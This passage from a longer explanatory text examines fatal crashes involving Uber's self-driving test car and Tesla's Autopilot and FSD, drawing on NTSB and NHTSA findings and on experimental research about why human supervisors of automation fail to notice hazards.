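The bottom of the console was outside the camera's view, so the video shows where Vasquez was looking but not what she was looking at. She told NTSB investigators that she had been using the tablet on the dashboard, which Uber's drivers used to record unusual events. Her lawyers later gave a different explanation.

| | Vasquez's interview with the NTSB | Her lawyers, 2021 and 2022 | Evidence from devices and video |
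|---|---|---|---|
| Personal phone | In her purse | On the passenger seat | Her Hulu account streamed a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. |
| Work phone | On the passenger seat | Near her right knee | Her lawyers cite a police examination showing that it had no Hulu app |
| What she was looking at | The tablet | Work messages | Her gaze was on the bottom of the console; the tablet registered no input for the last 19 minutes |

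The tablet's data contradict the operator's claim that she was using it. They cannot show whether she glanced at it, but the video shows her looking below it, and the tablet was not displaying anything that needed a response.

The streaming records come from Hulu, an online television service, and cover the whole trip, including a few minutes before the car reached a public road. Bloomberg News' *Uber's 'safety driver' was watching 'The Voice' before self-driving crash* (2018) reported that the police used the records to refute the safety driver's statement that she had not been using her mobile devices. The Los Angeles Times' *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed ‘The Voice’ just before deadly Arizona crash* (2018) reported the police's conclusion that the crash would not have happened if she had not been distracted.

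After prosecutors charged her over the death, her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison (2022), argued in *Demand For Dismissal*, a letter to the county attorney, that she was only listening to the show, which Uber allowed. They wrote that her personal phone, which had the Hulu app, had a gold case, while the phone near her knee in the video had a black one. They said Uber required her to monitor the black phone constantly for messages from headquarters. According to ABC15's *Defense claims woman falsely charged for Uber crash* (2022), their position was that she was reading work-related chat messages instead of watching television.

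This account fits the streaming records, which show that a programme was playing but not that anyone was watching it. It also explains why Vasquez kept looking down. But it conflicts with what she first told the NTSB about where both phones were and what she was doing. Its details also changed. In the 2021 motion, as Phoenix New Times described it, she was listening through an earpiece, and Uber allowed drivers to use the work phone for chat. In the 2022 letter, the sound came through the car's Bluetooth, and Uber required her to follow the messages.

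A detective told the grand jury that he had counted at least 166 times when the operator looked toward her right knee, and that she was sometimes smiling or laughing. This is more consistent with watching a television show than with reading messages from work, although she could have been laughing at something she heard.

Kratter and Morrison also argued that the police's mistakes had tainted the NTSB's report. The NTSB relied on the police for the streaming records but did its own analysis of the video of the operator's gaze. In describing that video, it wrote only that she took "a cell phone" from a backpack and put it in the console, but in its conclusions it identified the phone as her personal one.

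In either version, Vasquez was looking away from the road for about five of the last six seconds. The difference matters more for judging Uber. Its written policy banned phone use at the wheel, so if the lawyers are right, the company was sending its drivers messages that encouraged them to break that policy.

### One driver instead of two

When Vasquez started at Uber in June 2017, each test car carried two people. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, and the other sat beside the driver and recorded anything unusual on a laptop. In September and October 2017 Uber combined the two jobs. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had made recording simple enough for the driver to do alone, and that the change let it put more cars on the road. Vasquez had begun her training in the recording role and switched to driving alone on 25 October.

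The NTSB concluded that this change weakened supervision. The driver now had to look away from the road sometimes to use the tablet. There was also no longer a second person in the car to watch the road and, by being there, remind the driver to pay attention. A driver probably would not have looked at a phone for a third of the trip with a colleague in the next seat, whether the phone was showing television or work messages.

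Uber could have partly replaced the colleague by checking the video from inside its cars. Supervisors told investigators that they rarely did so, and Uber said that it usually made spot checks after a report that someone might have broken a rule. Even with these limited checks, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine, although its disciplinary policy called for dismissal. The number of drivers who used their phones unnoticed is unknown, but managers should have realized from 18 cases in so few checks that the problem went beyond one or two people.

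The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had watched a video of Vasquez before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, no colleague had reported her, and she had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017. The reward was based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, so it was weak evidence of how well she watched the road.

Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department or formal safety plan. The head of operations was also the safety manager but had no experience in safety management. Phoenix New Times reported that Robbie Miller, an operations manager, emailed his superiors five days before the crash, and shortly before he quit, to complain of frequent minor crashes and managers who ignored safety concerns.

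The crash record gave less warning of the collision that killed Herzberg. It listed 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. Another vehicle had hit Uber's car in 33 of them, and Uber's car had not hit a pedestrian in any.

### The NTSB's findings

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It described her long periods of looking away as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less well when it has usually worked.

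The website Visual Expert objects that this verdict contradicts the NTSB's own analysis, which emphasised that people perform much worse when supervising a self-driving car than when driving an ordinary one. The criticism is partly fair, because the NTSB named one person's inattention as the cause after writing that humans are "very poor at this task". But general limits on attention do not fully explain Vasquez's behaviour. The show was already playing before the car reached a public road, so on the NTSB's account she had not simply lost concentration after a long, uneventful drive.

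The NTSB named three contributing factors at Uber: inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of drivers, and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency. It attributed all three to the company's poor safety culture. In a separate statement, Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and accused Uber itself of complacency for removing the second person when testing seemed to be going well.

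Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk was also a factor. Tests found methamphetamine in her blood at a level that strongly indicated impairment, and the NTSB thought the drug had possibly affected her perception and judgement. The last factor was insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department. The state did not require companies to apply for permission to test self-driving cars with a person on board. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, investigators learned that state bodies had collected no information from the companies to monitor the safety of their testing.

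## Drivers who passed the attention checks and did not react: the Tesla Autopilot crashes

Uber could review video after a trip to see whether its test drivers had been watching the road, though it rarely did. Tesla's customers are ordinary motorists with no employer to review their driving, so Tesla built an attention check into the car. NHTSA later found that drivers had passed this check and still crashed into things that an attentive person would have seen.

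### Autosteer, cruise control and the steering-wheel check

Autopilot combines two features. Traffic-aware cruise control holds the speed the driver sets, slows down behind a slower vehicle and speeds up again when the lane is clear. Autosteer finds the lane markings and steers to keep the car between them. A driver can use the cruise control alone, but Autosteer works only while the cruise control is on.

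To check for a driver, the car measured torque, the turning force on the steering wheel. The weight of a person's hands was enough to register. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) describes what the 2016 software did when it detected no torque:

1. The instrument panel displayed the message "Hold Steering Wheel".
2. If there was still no torque, the car sounded a chime, and then a louder one.
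3. A final message told the driver to put both hands on the wheel to maintain speed.
4. If the driver did not respond, the car slowed to a stop in its lane and switched on its hazard lights.

Touching the wheel restarted the sequence, and a driver could do this any number of times. Above 45 mph, the first message appeared after one to five minutes. It came later if the car was following another vehicle. At 45 mph or below, no message appeared except on certain curves.

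In September 2016 Tesla shortened the wait above 45 mph to two or three minutes. It also made Autosteer switch off after three warnings and stay off for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. The wait was still longer than under a United Nations regulation then about to take effect, which required a visual warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and a controlled switch-off after a minute.

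### Williston: 25 seconds of contact in 37 minutes

A crash near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016 showed how little drivers had to do to pass the attention check. The driver, a 40-year-old man, died when his Model S hit the side of a truck's trailer at 74 mph. The truck was turning left across his side of a divided highway.

Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of his 41-minute trip. The car detected his hands on the wheel seven times during those 37 minutes, for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1 per cent of the time. The longest gap between detections was nearly six minutes. The car displayed the first message seven times and sounded the first chime six times, but it never reached the second chime because, by the software's rules, he had responded every time.

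His last action was to raise the set speed, 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash. The NTSB calculated that he could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see the truck and respond. The car's data showed no sign that he braked or steered. The car did not react either. No part had broken, but Tesla had not designed Autopilot or the car's emergency braking to recognise traffic crossing its path.

In the owner's manual, Tesla told drivers to use Autosteer only on roads that traffic enters and leaves by ramps, where a truck would not normally turn across the lanes. But the software allowed drivers to turn Autosteer on wherever the car detected lane markings, including on this highway.

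The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It also said that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the car driver stay disengaged for so long. Investigators could not determine why he was inattentive. They found no evidence that he was using a device, but crash damage made their examination of his phone and one laptop inconclusive.

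### Mountain View: the last ten seconds

On 23 March 2018, Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer, was driving his Model X to work on southbound US 101 in Mountain View, California. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, he was in the second lane from the left. The far-left lane splits off there towards another highway. A paved area called the gore lies between the two lanes and ends at a concrete barrier. A crash attenuator, which crumples to absorb an impact, normally protects the end of the barrier. An earlier crash had wrecked the attenuator, and California's transport department had not repaired it.

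The safety magazine ISHN published the NTSB's account of the last ten seconds, which came from data stored in the car.

| Seconds before impact | Distance to the attenuator | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 6 | More than 560 feet | The car follows another vehicle at 64 to 66 mph, with cruise control set to 75 mph |
| 5.9 | 560 feet | Autosteer starts steering left, towards the gore; the car detects no hands on the wheel from here on |
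| 3.9 | 375 feet | The car no longer detects a vehicle ahead and begins to accelerate from 61.9 mph |
| 0 | 0 | The car hits the attenuator at 70.8 mph |

The collision warning did not sound, the automatic emergency brakes did not operate, and Huang neither braked nor steered. He died in hospital.

The cruise control accelerated the car, as it normally does whenever it detects an empty lane ahead. The software kept running and did not indicate a fault, so the only signs of one were the car's movement and the view through the windscreen.

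ABC7 News reported that Autopilot had steered towards the same spot on several of Huang's earlier trips and that he had taken control to stay in his lane. He therefore knew that the car could go wrong there and how to correct it, so he probably did not fail to act because he misunderstood the automation. Distraction is a better explanation. His phone records showed a game open on the screen during the trip, and the NTSB concluded that the game had probably distracted him.

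Huang had also satisfied the torque check more fully than the Williston driver. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported from the NTSB's preliminary findings that Autopilot had been on for 18 minutes and 55 seconds, during which the car gave two visual alerts and one audible alert. In the final minute it detected his hands on the wheel three times, for a total of 34 seconds. The Truth About Cars' *NTSB Report Says Tesla Was Accelerating* (2018) notes that all three alerts came more than 15 minutes before the crash.

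The NTSB attributed the crash to limitations in Autopilot that led it to steer into the gore, Huang's probable distraction by the game, and his overreliance on the system. It listed the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor and found that the broken attenuator had made his injuries worse.

### Why hands on the wheel did not mean eyes on the road

Like the relief-valve light at Three Mile Island, the torque reading was an indirect sign. Tesla used it to judge whether someone was supervising, but it measured only whether someone was pushing on the wheel. The two usually go together in ordinary driving, because a person has to look at the road to steer. When Autosteer is steering, a driver can rest a hand on the wheel and look at a phone.

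The NTSB made the same point in its Williston report, writing that driving is mainly a visual task and torque is therefore "a poor surrogate means" of measuring a driver's engagement. The reset rule made the problem worse because a driver could silence a warning by touching the wheel, without looking up for more than a moment. Shorter intervals would have made drivers touch the wheel more often, but the Mountain View data suggest this alone would not have been enough. Huang's hands were on the wheel for more than half of the final minute, and the car began to leave its lane just as they came off.

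In 2018 a Model S in Culver City, California, hit a parked fire truck that had its emergency lights on. The NTSB's *Factual Report of Investigation* (2019) records that the fire truck was empty and the Tesla's driver reported no injuries. According to Fortune (2019), the car had not detected his hands on the wheel for the last 3 minutes and 41 seconds before the crash. A 2019 crash in Delray Beach, Florida, resembled the one in Williston. ISHN reported that a truck crossed in front of a Tesla on Autopilot and the Tesla's driver died.

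After reviewing all four crashes, the NTSB warned in 2020 that drivers would continue to misuse Autopilot unless Tesla improved its driver monitoring. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tesla's Autopilot failed distracted driver, report says* quoted the agency's finding that "the risk for future crashes will remain".

### NHTSA's review of 956 crashes

Four investigations cannot show how common this kind of crash is. In January 2017, NHTSA, which can order recalls, closed an investigation prompted by the Williston crash without finding a defect in Autopilot or the emergency braking. It later looked for a pattern in a much larger set of crashes, and by August 2023 it had 956 to review in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use.

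Investigators studied the cars' camera video, data recorders and logs for 446 crashes between early 2018 and August 2022. The evidence was weaker for the other 510, which happened in the following year, because investigators relied mainly on Tesla's written descriptions and had video and logs for only some.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed the investigation, excluded 489 crashes, about half, as irrelevant or too poorly documented. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

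- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path.
- In 145, the car lost its grip on a wet or otherwise slippery road, usually leaving its lane almost at once.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had apparently cancelled Autosteer by accident.

All 13 fatal crashes among the 467 were frontal. Frontal crashes also give the most direct evidence of whether drivers were watching, because the hazard was ahead of them. In 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA had enough data to work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact.

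| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

An attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to react in 59 of the 109 crashes. Investigators established how drivers responded in 135 incidents. In 82 per cent of these, the driver braked less than one second before the crash or not at all, and in 78 per cent, the driver steered that late or not at all.

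One of the fatal crashes happened in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, seven years after the Williston crash. A Model Y at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it. Four months earlier, in North Carolina, another Model Y seriously injured a child getting off a school bus. Both the bus and the child would have been visible to an attentive driver.

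These figures are strong evidence that the drivers who crashed were not supervising closely enough. They do not measure how often Autopilot drivers in general fail to react, because a driver who brakes in time avoids the crash and does not appear in the data. Even if most drivers react, the few who do not will account for most of the crashes.

### The comparison with other makers

NHTSA also asked other manufacturers for information and tested their Level 2 systems on the road. It called Tesla an "industry outlier" because Autopilot had a weak check on the driver and kept operating in a wide range of conditions. A weak check matters less in a car that often hands control back, because the driver has to stay involved. Autopilot was easy to switch on and did more of the driving, which NHTSA thought gave drivers greater confidence in it.

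NHTSA thought Autopilot's response to manual steering could discourage people from taking part in the driving. When a driver tried to adjust the car's path by hand, Autopilot resisted and then Autosteer switched off. A driver who wanted to move slightly away from a truck in the next lane, for example, had to overcome the resistance and then switch Autosteer back on. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer, paused their lane-keeping and then resumed it automatically.

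NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot", which it said suggests that the driver is not in control, whereas other makers generally use words like "assist" or "team". This argument is plausible, but NHTSA's published analysis gives no measurements of how the name affected drivers' beliefs. The argument also fits some crashes better than others. The NTSB thought the Williston driver did not understand Autopilot's limits, but Huang had already seen the car head for the barrier and corrected it himself.

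NHTSA did not name the other makers or give scores for their systems in its account of the comparison, so outsiders cannot check how far behind Tesla was. The same problem also occurred with BlueCruise, a Ford system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. The NTSB (2026) investigated two fatal BlueCruise crashes from 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which Fords hit stationary vehicles and three people died in total. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before the crashes.

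Ford's system monitored where the driver was looking, which is a closer measure of attention than steering-wheel torque. But it missed some glances away from the road, and it could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. A camera is therefore a better measure than torque only if its software can tell what the driver is looking at.

### Tesla's defence

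*Tesla Blames Driver in Latest Fatal Model X Crash* (Korosec, 2018) reported that Tesla held the driver, Huang, at fault for the Mountain View crash. Tesla had already given its reasons in a blog post, which the Los Angeles Times (2018) quoted. It said that Huang had received several visual warnings and an audible one earlier in the drive, and that he then had about five seconds and 150 metres of clear view of the barrier but did nothing. Tesla also said that the missing protection on the barrier had made the crash worse.

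The NTSB's findings largely support these facts, but the agency blamed both the driver and Autopilot. The warnings were about hands on the wheel, and Huang had met that requirement for much of the final minute. Autosteer had also steered him towards the barrier. On 12 April 2018, the day after Korosec's report, the NTSB notified Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that it was removing the company as a party to the investigation.

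Tesla also told reporters in 2017, according to KQED, that Autopilot improves safety overall. This could be true even if every NTSB finding is correct, because the system might cause some crashes by encouraging inattention but prevent more by keeping cars in their lanes and at a safe distance. Testing the claim requires a crash rate for driving with Autopilot on and a fair rate to compare it with.

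### Why there is no reliable crash rate

For some years, Tesla's best evidence was a figure from NHTSA's 2017 report, which stated that the crash rate of Tesla's cars had dropped by almost 40 per cent after Autosteer was installed. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2018) noted that Tesla repeatedly cited this figure while both Tesla and NHTSA kept the underlying data from the public.

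The figure was weak evidence. It compared crash rates before and after Autosteer was installed, so it did not measure crashes while the feature was on. *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim* points out that, according to a footnote in the agency's own report, only about a third of the cars had travelled any distance before they received Autopilot, so the "before" rate came from a much smaller group.

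By 2024 NHTSA was warning that gaps in Tesla's data made the true crash rate uncertain. Tesla learns of most crashes by telemetry, data the car sends over the mobile network. This fails if there is no signal or if the crash breaks the antenna. Telemetry also mostly covers crashes severe enough to fire an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or the device that raises the bonnet to protect a pedestrian. Airbags fire in only 18 per cent of police-recorded crashes in America. NHTSA found that Tesla's telemetry had missed crashes with Autopilot on, including some severe ones.

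Tesla's published crash rates generally count only crashes in which one of these devices fired. Comparing them with a rate for all police-reported crashes would make Tesla's cars look more than five times safer because of this difference in counting alone. A rate for all driving is also a poor comparison because Autopilot is intended for motorways, which have fewer junctions and pedestrians.

Other gaps in the data make Tesla look worse than it is. Most of its competitors rely on customers to report crashes, so they hear about fewer of them. NHTSA therefore did not base its finding on a simple count of reports. It also considered how long each hazard was visible and whether the driver could have avoided the crash. This evidence supports the conclusion that Autopilot's checks were too weak, but it does not show whether Autopilot makes driving safer or more dangerous overall.

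Independent investigators cannot easily fill these gaps. In the Williston investigation, the NTSB had to rely on Tesla to retrieve and interpret the car's data because no commercial tool could read it. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* notes that cars are still not required to record how their driving automation was operating.

### Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and the federal investigations

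Tesla also sells a more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. FSD's functions include following a route, turning, changing lanes and parking, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). The driver must still watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. Tesla added "(Supervised)" to the name after experts and regulators complained that "Full Self-Driving" was misleading, according to Condon's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

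NHTSA has two main investigations of FSD. It opened the first in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA is concerned that the system failed to alert drivers to take control in conditions such as fog. In spring 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage that can lead to a recall. The investigation now covers 3.2 million cars.

The second began in October 2025 and covered 2.88 million cars. It concerns 58 reports of Teslas breaking traffic laws, for example by driving through red lights or changing lanes into oncoming traffic. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six cases, a car entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle.

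Opening an investigation does not establish a defect, and neither of these investigations had led to a recall by mid-July 2026. Over the previous decade, NHTSA had also opened 46 special investigations of individual crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance, and people died in more than a dozen of those crashes. One of the crashes was in Katy, Texas, in June 2026, and the NTSB found that the driver had overridden FSD by pressing the accelerator.

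### The fatal crashes reported in autumn 2026

Manufacturers must report driver-assistance crashes to NHTSA, and much of the recent record comes from journalists who matched these reports with local news. In *Tesla's record month*, Lambert (2026) counted 236 Tesla crashes in July 2026 with driver assistance in use, the highest monthly total so far. Four were fatal, and nobody had publicly linked them to Autopilot or FSD.

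In two of the fatal crashes that came to light in September, the Teslas had stopped on a motorway and other vehicles hit them, whereas the Teslas in such crashes usually fail to stop. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* places one in Mesa, Arizona, and the other in Seminole County, Florida, both in October 2025. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla redacted the reasons from its filings.

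The car may have stopped because the software reacted to an obstacle that was not there, or because the driver braked. It may also have stopped because the driver was not responding, since stopping the car was the last step of Autopilot's torque check in 2016. Each explanation would mean a different fault, or none, and the public filings do not show which is right.

In October, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) described a crash on Route 55 in which a Tesla crossed the central reservation and killed Phillip Eastman, a school board member. Tesla's data showed that driver assistance was engaged, but the company had again redacted the details. On 18 November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more cases, also from redacted federal records.

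In the filings, "engaged" means that the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact, so the driver may already have taken over by the time of the crash. The public versions do not distinguish between Autopilot and FSD in these cases. Tesla itself reported that driver assistance was in use shortly before these people died, but no federal investigation has yet confirmed the allegation that it caused their deaths.

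The growing number of crashes is also hard to interpret. Tesla advertises that FSD has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter strongly critical of the company, disputes this using NHTSA's crash reports. These included 950 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in which airbags deployed from January to September 2026. Compared with a year earlier, crashes rose 160 per cent on motorways and 186 per cent on other roads.

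Motorhead argues that crashes grew faster than the distance driven. The share of FSD driving off motorways also rose, from 36 to 42 per cent between Tesla's reports of November 2025 and October 2026. City streets are harder to drive on, so that shift could raise crashes per mile even if neither the software nor the drivers' attention had got worse.

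## Why supervisors stop noticing: the evidence on attention

The logs from the Tesla crashes show that most of the drivers braked and steered very late or not at all, but they do not show why. Investigators often put this down to inattention, a word that covers at least three different failures:

- Not looking. In Tempe, Vasquez looked down for about five of the last six seconds. In Mountain View, a game on his phone had probably distracted Huang.
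- Looking without expecting to have to act. At Three Mile Island, Zewe knew that the discharge pipe was hot but thought he could explain it. Some of the Tesla drivers may have made a similar mistake and expected the car to brake.
- Overload. At Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms competed for the operators' attention. On Air France 447, the crew had to pick out the stall warning from other cockpit sounds.

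A reminder to look up may help a driver who is reading a phone, but not one who is already watching the road and trusts the car. Another alarm can also make overload worse.

Automatic steering makes it easier to look away, because the driver's eyes no longer have to guide the hands. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) cites an experiment in which drivers with automatic steering looked further ahead than those steering by hand, but were less stable when they took over to avoid an obstacle. According to *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* (2025), earlier studies found that drivers using hands-off Level 2 systems had a more scattered gaze and looked less at the centre of the road and at places where safety-critical hazards could appear.

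Some drivers choose to do something else, but attention can also drift unintentionally. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022) notes that people's minds tend to wander when driving is monotonous, as it often is under automation. A driver whose mind is wandering may still be looking at the road, so an eye-tracking camera could miss the problem.

### Missed failures in a flight simulation

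Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first empirical evidence that steady automation makes people worse at catching its failures. Forty people ran a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They kept the aircraft on target by hand and managed its fuel while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed.

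The researchers varied the routine's reliability, the percentage of malfunctions it detected. For some participants, reliability stayed either high or low throughout. For others, it switched between low and high every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was substantially worse at noticing the routine's failures than the variable-reliability group.

The experiment compared automation that performed steadily with automation whose performance changed, and the steady condition included a routine that was consistently poor. This complicates a claim in the NTSB's Tempe report that better automation makes the operator more likely to become complacent. Other research the agency cited links low failure rates to poor detection, but in this experiment predictability mattered too. Changes in a routine's performance may give people a reason to keep checking it.

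Participants caught failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the routine was steady. The steady routine made them worse at catching failures when they also had two other tasks that needed their hands and eyes. This finding fits a busy cockpit better than the Uber car, where the driver's main job was to watch. Vasquez did have a competing activity, but according to the NTSB, she had brought it with her. The experiment lasted two hours in total, so it cannot show what happens to someone who does nothing but monitor for months.

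### Hitting an obstacle in plain view

Supervisors can look at a hazard and still fail to avoid it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 Volvo employees. Each participant supervised a Volvo XC90 that steered itself and followed another car, mostly at 70 km/h. The automation performed almost perfectly for 30 minutes. Then the car in front swerved round an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, which the participant's car would reach in about three seconds. Participants could also have glimpsed the obstacle on a bend about 14 seconds before reaching it.

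| | Drivers | Instructions | Did the car brake for the obstacle? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 30 | Brief request to supervise | Yes | 1 driver began steering before the car braked |
| Experiment 2 | 16 | Two-page manual on the driver's role and the car's limits | No | 5 hit the bag |
| Experiment 3 | 60 | Half an hour of training, with video of an obstacle that the car did not detect | No | 16 hit the bag or inflatable car |

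In the first experiment, 11 of the 30 drivers looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time. The longest look away lasted 39.6 seconds, and one driver was asleep when the obstacle appeared. In the later experiments, the researchers added attention reminders. These largely kept drivers' eyes on the road, but 21 of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) still hit the obstacle.

Half of the drivers in the third experiment also had to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of these 30 crashed, compared with seven of the 30 without that requirement, a difference small enough to be chance. Seven of the nine who crashed had their hands on the wheel as they approached the obstacle.

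Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers who crashed had expected the car to deal with the obstacle. One said, "I thought the car would steer away from the bag." On a seven-point scale, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the obstacle. But the drivers gave these ratings after the event, and someone who has just hit a bag may report high trust partly to explain the crash.

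The main finding, that drivers crashed with their eyes on the object, also slightly simplifies the data. In the third experiment, 38 per cent of the drivers who crashed had glanced away at some point in the last five seconds, against 7 per cent of those who did not crash, so looking away was still associated with crashing. The clearest evidence that looking is not enough comes from the second experiment, in which all five drivers who hit the bag faced the road ahead for the whole of the last five seconds.

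Four of those five said they had not noticed the bag until the car in front swerved. They may have looked towards it without taking it in, which is a different problem from seeing it and waiting for their own car to act. Victor and colleagues favoured wrong expectations as the explanation but did not rule this out.

The setting probably made people more passive than they would be on a public road. Participants knew they were in a study and rode with two test leaders, one of them a backup safety driver. Some participants said afterwards that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous. The 28 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how often real drivers would crash, but the experiment shows that a person can pass both a gaze check and a hands-on-wheel check and still fail to act.

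### Five drives through a simulated city

People use driver assistance for months or years, so a single session may miss how their habits change. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports on 45 people who each made five 25-minute drives in a simulator at the Technical University of Munich, with one or two days between drives. The simulated car had a hands-free Level 2 system that tracked drivers' gaze and warned them after they looked away for five seconds, or for a total of 10 seconds in any 30-second period.

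For 22 of the drivers, the system handled everything on the first four drives. On each drive, the other 23 met five situations that the system could not handle. Each time, it signaled them to take over and switched off four seconds later.

Near the end of the fifth drive, the system failed without warning in both groups. It did not slow down for a 10 km/h speed limit sign and kept driving towards a construction barrier 50 metres beyond it. At 30 km/h, a driver had about six seconds between the sign and the barrier.

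| | No earlier requests to take over | Earlier requests to take over |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 22 | 23 |
| Intervened only after passing the sign, or not at all | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or collided | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

Most drivers avoided the barrier, but more than a quarter hit it or came very close, even though the car was monitoring their gaze according to current rules. Drivers looked away about 20 per cent of the time throughout the five drives. Individual glances away seemed to get longer, especially in the group with the trouble-free system, but the researchers did not test that trend statistically.

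Drivers who had received requests to take over reacted sooner to the silent failure. They also looked more often at the instrument panel and reported less trust in the system. Nkusi and colleagues had thought the requests might instead make drivers less careful by teaching them to wait for a warning.

The requests may not have caused all of these differences. The researchers ran the two groups as separate studies about six months apart and did not assign people to them at random. The group that received the requests already trusted the system less before its first drive. It also had more daily drivers (35 per cent against 14), who might have reacted faster anyway. There were too few collisions to compare. Nobody drove the same stretch by hand, so the results cannot show how much of the late reaction came from the automation.

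Researchers also disagree about how far such findings apply to professional work. A meta-analysis, which statistically pools earlier studies, found that the more of a job automation does, the better people perform while it works and the worse they cope when it fails. In 2019, Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether this pattern holds in complex real-world settings. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, arguing that the two had not properly tested it.

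### How rarely one person meets a serious failure

Every participant in the Volvo and Munich experiments met a failure within a few hours of driving, but a supervisor in ordinary work may never meet one. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and Vasquez had driven it 73 times in autonomous mode. If a serious failure, one that will kill or badly injure someone unless the driver acts, happened once in 50,000 trips, her chance of meeting one in those 73 trips would have been roughly 1 in 685 (73 ÷ 50,000).

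The true rate of serious failures was probably higher, because drivers may have prevented other crashes by taking over. The table shows that a higher rate changes the result only slightly.

| Assumed rate of serious failures | Expected number in 73 trips | Chance of meeting none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 trips | 0.0015 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 5,000 trips | 0.015 | 98.6% |
| 1 in 500 trips | 0.15 | 86% |

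At the lowest of these rates, a driver would need about 34,700 trips, 475 times as many as Vasquez made, to have a 50% chance of encountering a serious failure. This calculation treats every trip as equally risky, although the software was changing and traffic varied. The NTSB also did not say in how many of the 50,000 trips the cars drove themselves.

A trouble-free record of this length is very weak evidence of safety. Even if the car had failed seriously once in every 25 trips, about one driver in 20 would have completed 73 trips without seeing a failure. One death in 50,000 trips of 11.2 miles is one in about 900,000 kilometres. Victor and colleagues cite a Swedish figure for ordinary cars of one severe or fatal crash in 39.1 million kilometres. A single crash gives only a rough rate, and choosing this route because the crash happened there makes Uber's rate look worse. But a car can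 be many times more dangerous than an ordinary one and still seem faultless to almost everyone who supervises it.

Vasquez did meet minor trouble, and sometimes the car alerted her to it. About 19 minutes before the crash, according to the NTSB, an alert told her that the automated driving system was disengaging. She took control three seconds later and soon switched the system back on. She could respond promptly to a warning, but the car gave her none about Herzberg in time to act. In Uber's record of earlier crashes, the automation had driven a car into something only once, when it hit a bent bollard.

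### The dispute over complacency

The NTSB's definition of automation complacency refers to "less-than-adequate monitoring". The agency's sources included a 2000 paper by Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who criticized how people use the term. They argued that nobody can call monitoring inadequate without first working out how much would have been adequate. Checking a reliable system less often can be the best use of a supervisor's time, and even someone who checks at the ideal rate will miss some signals. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their objection that calling people complacent blames them for missing those signals.

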